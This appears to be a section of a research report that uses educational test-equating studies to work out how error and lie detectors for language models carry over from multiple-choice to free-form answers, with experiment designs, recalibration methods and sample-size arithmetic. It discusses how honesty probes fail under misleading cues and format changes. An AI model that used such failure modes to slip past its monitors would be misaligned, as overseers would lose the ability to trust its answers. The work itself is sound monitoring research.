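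Scores from different years are hard to compare when a test mixes multiple-choice and free-response questions. Examinees remember essay questions and can pass them on, and graders may become stricter or more lenient from one year to the next. Many agencies therefore repeat only multiple-choice questions as anchors, which assumes that the groups differ as much in free-response skill as in multiple-choice skill.

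Kolen and Lee (2012), in *Mixed-Format Tests*, report a simulation with three colleagues that tested how far this assumption can fail. They based it on an Advanced Placement history exam with 70 multiple-choice questions, 22 of them in the anchor, and 3 free-response questions. They simulated two groups of 3,000 examinees 100 times for each combination of conditions, and counted a result as adequate if the systematic error was below half a point on a 124-point scale. With the better of the two main equating methods, the required correlation between the two skills rose quickly with the difference between the groups:

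| Difference in ability (standard deviations) | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5, the lowest they tried |
| 0.1 | About 0.7 |
| 0.2 | About 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | Even 1.0 was not enough |

The half-point standard is strict. On a coarser reporting scale, a correlation of 0.7 was enough for a difference of 0.3.

Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, studied a real licensing exam for educators. It had 80 multiple-choice questions worth 70% of the score and 7 free-response questions worth the rest, and the corrected correlation between the two parts was about 0.70. The agency had given each of two versions twice, so the questions were identical and any shift had to come from the examinees or the graders. For the benchmark, the new graders regraded the free responses of more than 500 earlier examinees per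 version. The table shows the typical error of cheaper methods, in points:

| Anchor | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice only, all earlier examinees | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Both parts, with the old grades | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Both parts, regraded by one person instead of two | 0.33 to 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.31 |

The testing program regards half a point as large, so the multiple-choice anchor failed even though it contained every multiple-choice question on the exam. Reusing the old grades failed because the new graders were about 0.8 points stricter on version A and 0.7 points more lenient on version B. The practical effect was small, though, since at the most common passing score, equating through multiple choice alone gave every examinee the same result as the benchmark.

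Multiple-choice anchors did worse on tests with more free response. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008), in *Equating of Mixed-Format Tests in Large-Scale Assessments*, found much larger bias with a multiple-choice anchor, or with old free-response grades, than with regrading. Liao and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Kim, Walker and McHale in which multiple choice made up a third of the score, and both the multiple-choice anchor and the old grades were off by about 1.5 points. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Equating Designs for Constructed-Response Tests in Large-Scale Assessments* linked tests made up entirely of free-response questions, which is the closest parallel to moving a detector to a new format. Of its four designs, reusing old grades gave the largest bias and an outside multiple-choice anchor gave the second largest.

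### Where the analogy with detectors holds

Walker and Kim (2010), in *Examining Two Strategies to Link Mixed-Format Tests Using Multiple-Choice Anchors*, write that a multiple-choice anchor can work if either both parts of the test measure the same thing or the relationship between the multiple-choice part and the whole test is the same in both groups.

An operator can safely reuse a detector threshold set on multiple-choice answers for free-form answers if a given score means the same thing in both formats. If scores differ between formats, the operator can safely adjust the threshold as long as the difference is stable across models. Suppose scores were 0.1 lower on free-form answers for each of ten earlier models. The operator could lower the threshold by 0.1 for an eleventh, but would be assuming that the new model resembles the others.

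If researchers grade multiple-choice answers with an answer key and free-form answers with a language model, a difference in grading standards can look like a change in the detector's performance. They can avoid this by having the same people regrade a sample from both formats.

The analogy is limited because equating adjusts the total scores of large groups, while a detector has to identify which individual answers are wrong. The equating errors in Liao and colleagues' study were at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, but an adjustment that accurate for totals could still leave a detector unable to pick out wrong answers. Equating also requires both versions of a test to measure the same thing under the same conditions and with equal reliability. Changing the answer format violates at least the requirement of equal conditions.

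Matching the two sets of scores can even do harm. Suppose a model gets 13% of answers wrong with options and 29% without, roughly the rates for the news chatbots, and the threshold flags the top 13% of multiple-choice scores. Matching by percentile would flag the top 13% of free-text scores. Even if the detector ranked every wrong answer above every right one, it would catch only 13 of every 29 errors, or 45%. The operator needs to know how likely a free-text answer is to be wrong at each score. Moses calls this kind of link "prediction", and it requires graded answers in the new format.

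### An experiment that changes only the format

Existing transfer tests usually changed the questions, the task or the grading along with the format. A cleaner experiment would start with several thousand questions that make sense without answer options. One model would answer each question by choosing an option, writing a word or phrase, and writing a few paragraphs. It would generate every answer itself, with the same opportunity to reason first in each format. Sampling several answers to each question in each format would show how many grades change by chance alone.

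The options should be in random order so that the right answer isn't tied to a particular letter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also recommends breaking the link between the output symbol and the answer's meaning. In long answers, graders should mark the claim that answers the question separately from the rest. That claim can be compared with a one-letter or one-phrase answer, while the other claims show what other errors a longer text can contain.

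The researchers would then train the same type of detector on each format, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and test each of the three detectors on all three formats, which gives nine results. All versions of a question must be in the same set, either training or test, because a detector could otherwise learn which questions are hard and recognize them in another format. For scores that need no training, such as token probability, the researchers would choose a threshold in each format and apply it to all three.

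*The Truth Was Never Gone* also recommends reporting results for the unchanged probe alongside results for probes retrained for each condition. Suppose a probe trained on multiple choice has an AUROC of 0.60 on long answers. If a probe trained on long answers reaches 0.85, the activations contain a usable signal that the original probe did not detect. If the new probe also reaches only 0.60, more training data of the same kind may not help, and a different type of detector may be needed.

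Researchers should publish the full prompts, the tokens each detector reads and how it combines them. Kim and Kang show why these details matter by comparing token probability with stated confidence on identical answers. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than that of token probability measured after the bare question but not after the original prompt. The better method clearly changed between the two prompts in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Kim and Kang also insist that the score and the grade refer to the same answer. After the original prompt, scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own lowered the average token probability by 0.458.

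People should check a random sample of the grades in every format without seeing the detector's score or the automatic grade. For short answers, researchers can also hide the format from them by replacing each multiple-choice letter with the text of its option.

The same questions could supply the dishonest answers for the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Von Klinski and colleagues describe two more cues that such a test should separate from honesty. In one of their datasets, the prompt contains examples with wrong answers and a rule that rewards false answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one. In another, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so. Each of the eight earlier probes they tested failed on at least one of their three datasets of misleading cues.

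For each of the nine pairings, the report should give the AUROC, the calibration error, and the recall and false positive rate at the old threshold. Changes in these measures require different fixes, and a single accuracy figure would not show which had changed.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration leaves the detector alone and changes how the operator interprets its scores. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists three common methods: Platt scaling, temperature scaling and histogram binning. Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to graded answers in the new format:

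$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

Here *s* is the detector's score. If the fit gives *a* = 6 and *b* = −3, a score of 0.3 means a 23% chance that the answer is wrong, and a score of 0.8 means an 86% chance. The fit can correct scores that are all too low, too high or too close together. The operator can then choose a new threshold based on how much harm missed errors and false alarms would do.

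As long as *a* is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) makes this point about temperature scaling, which was fitted on 1,000 four-option questions and applied to another 1,000. Dividing the four letters' underlying scores by a temperature can swap the order of two questions whose top probabilities are close, so the AUROC may change a little. But temperature scaling can't restore the ranking if the detector no longer scores right answers above wrong ones.

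| Result in the new format | Repair |
|---|---|
| Ranking and calibration hold, but the threshold gives too many alarms or too few | Choose a new threshold |
| Ranking holds, calibration fails | Recalibrate, then choose a new threshold |
| Ranking fails, but a detector trained in the new format works | Retrain on the new format |
| Ranking fails even after retraining | Try another type of detector |

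If the ranking has disappeared, the fitted *a* will be close to zero and every answer will get about the average error rate. These estimates may be well calibrated, but they can't pick out errors. If the ranking has reversed, as it did for some lie detectors on exam answers, *a* will be negative. The operator could then invert the scores, but would be relying on an unexplained pattern that might reverse again with different questions.

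Setting a threshold doesn't always require labels. Cooney and colleagues chose the threshold for their "Did you lie?" probe so that it flagged 1% of ordinary free-text replies. This method is reasonable for a lie detector if ordinary replies are almost always honest. It works less well for an error detector, because ordinary replies contain errors that the detector should flag. The method doesn't measure how many lies or errors either detector misses.

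### How many answers to grade

Recall depends only on wrong answers, so the number of errors in the sample matters more than the number of answers. For a 95% confidence interval that extends ten percentage points either way, the number of wrong answers needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r\,(1-r)}{0.10^2}$$

where *r* is the recall. The worst case is a recall of 50%, which requires 97 wrong answers. A recall of 80% would require 62, but the operator doesn't know the recall in advance.

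If 5% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 97 / 0.05 = 1,940 graded answers will contain 97 errors on average, but nearly half of such samples will contain fewer. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of finding at least 97 should plan to grade about 2,300. At an error rate of 29%, about 335 answers would contain 97 errors on average. Estimating recall within five points instead of ten takes four times as many graded answers.

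The false positive rate is much easier to estimate. The 1,940 answers include about 1,843 correct ones, enough to measure a false positive rate of 5% to within one percentage point. The operator needs a separate set of graded answers to fit the recalibration and choose the threshold, since testing on the same answers would make the detector look better than it is.

Grading only the flagged answers can't measure recall, because the errors the detector missed are all in the unflagged answers. In long answers, several wrong claims in one text provide less information than the same number in separate texts. If each text with errors has five wrong claims and the detector's results on them correlate at 0.2, the sample needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many errors, or about 175.

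Small grading mistakes can also badly distort the estimate. Suppose an automatic grader finds all 97 errors but also marks 5% of the right answers as wrong, adding 92 false errors. A detector with a true recall of 64% and a false positive rate of 5% would then appear to have a recall of only 35%. A person could correct this by checking the 189 answers marked wrong instead of all 1,940. If the grader also misses some real errors, the person would need to check a sample of the answers marked right too.
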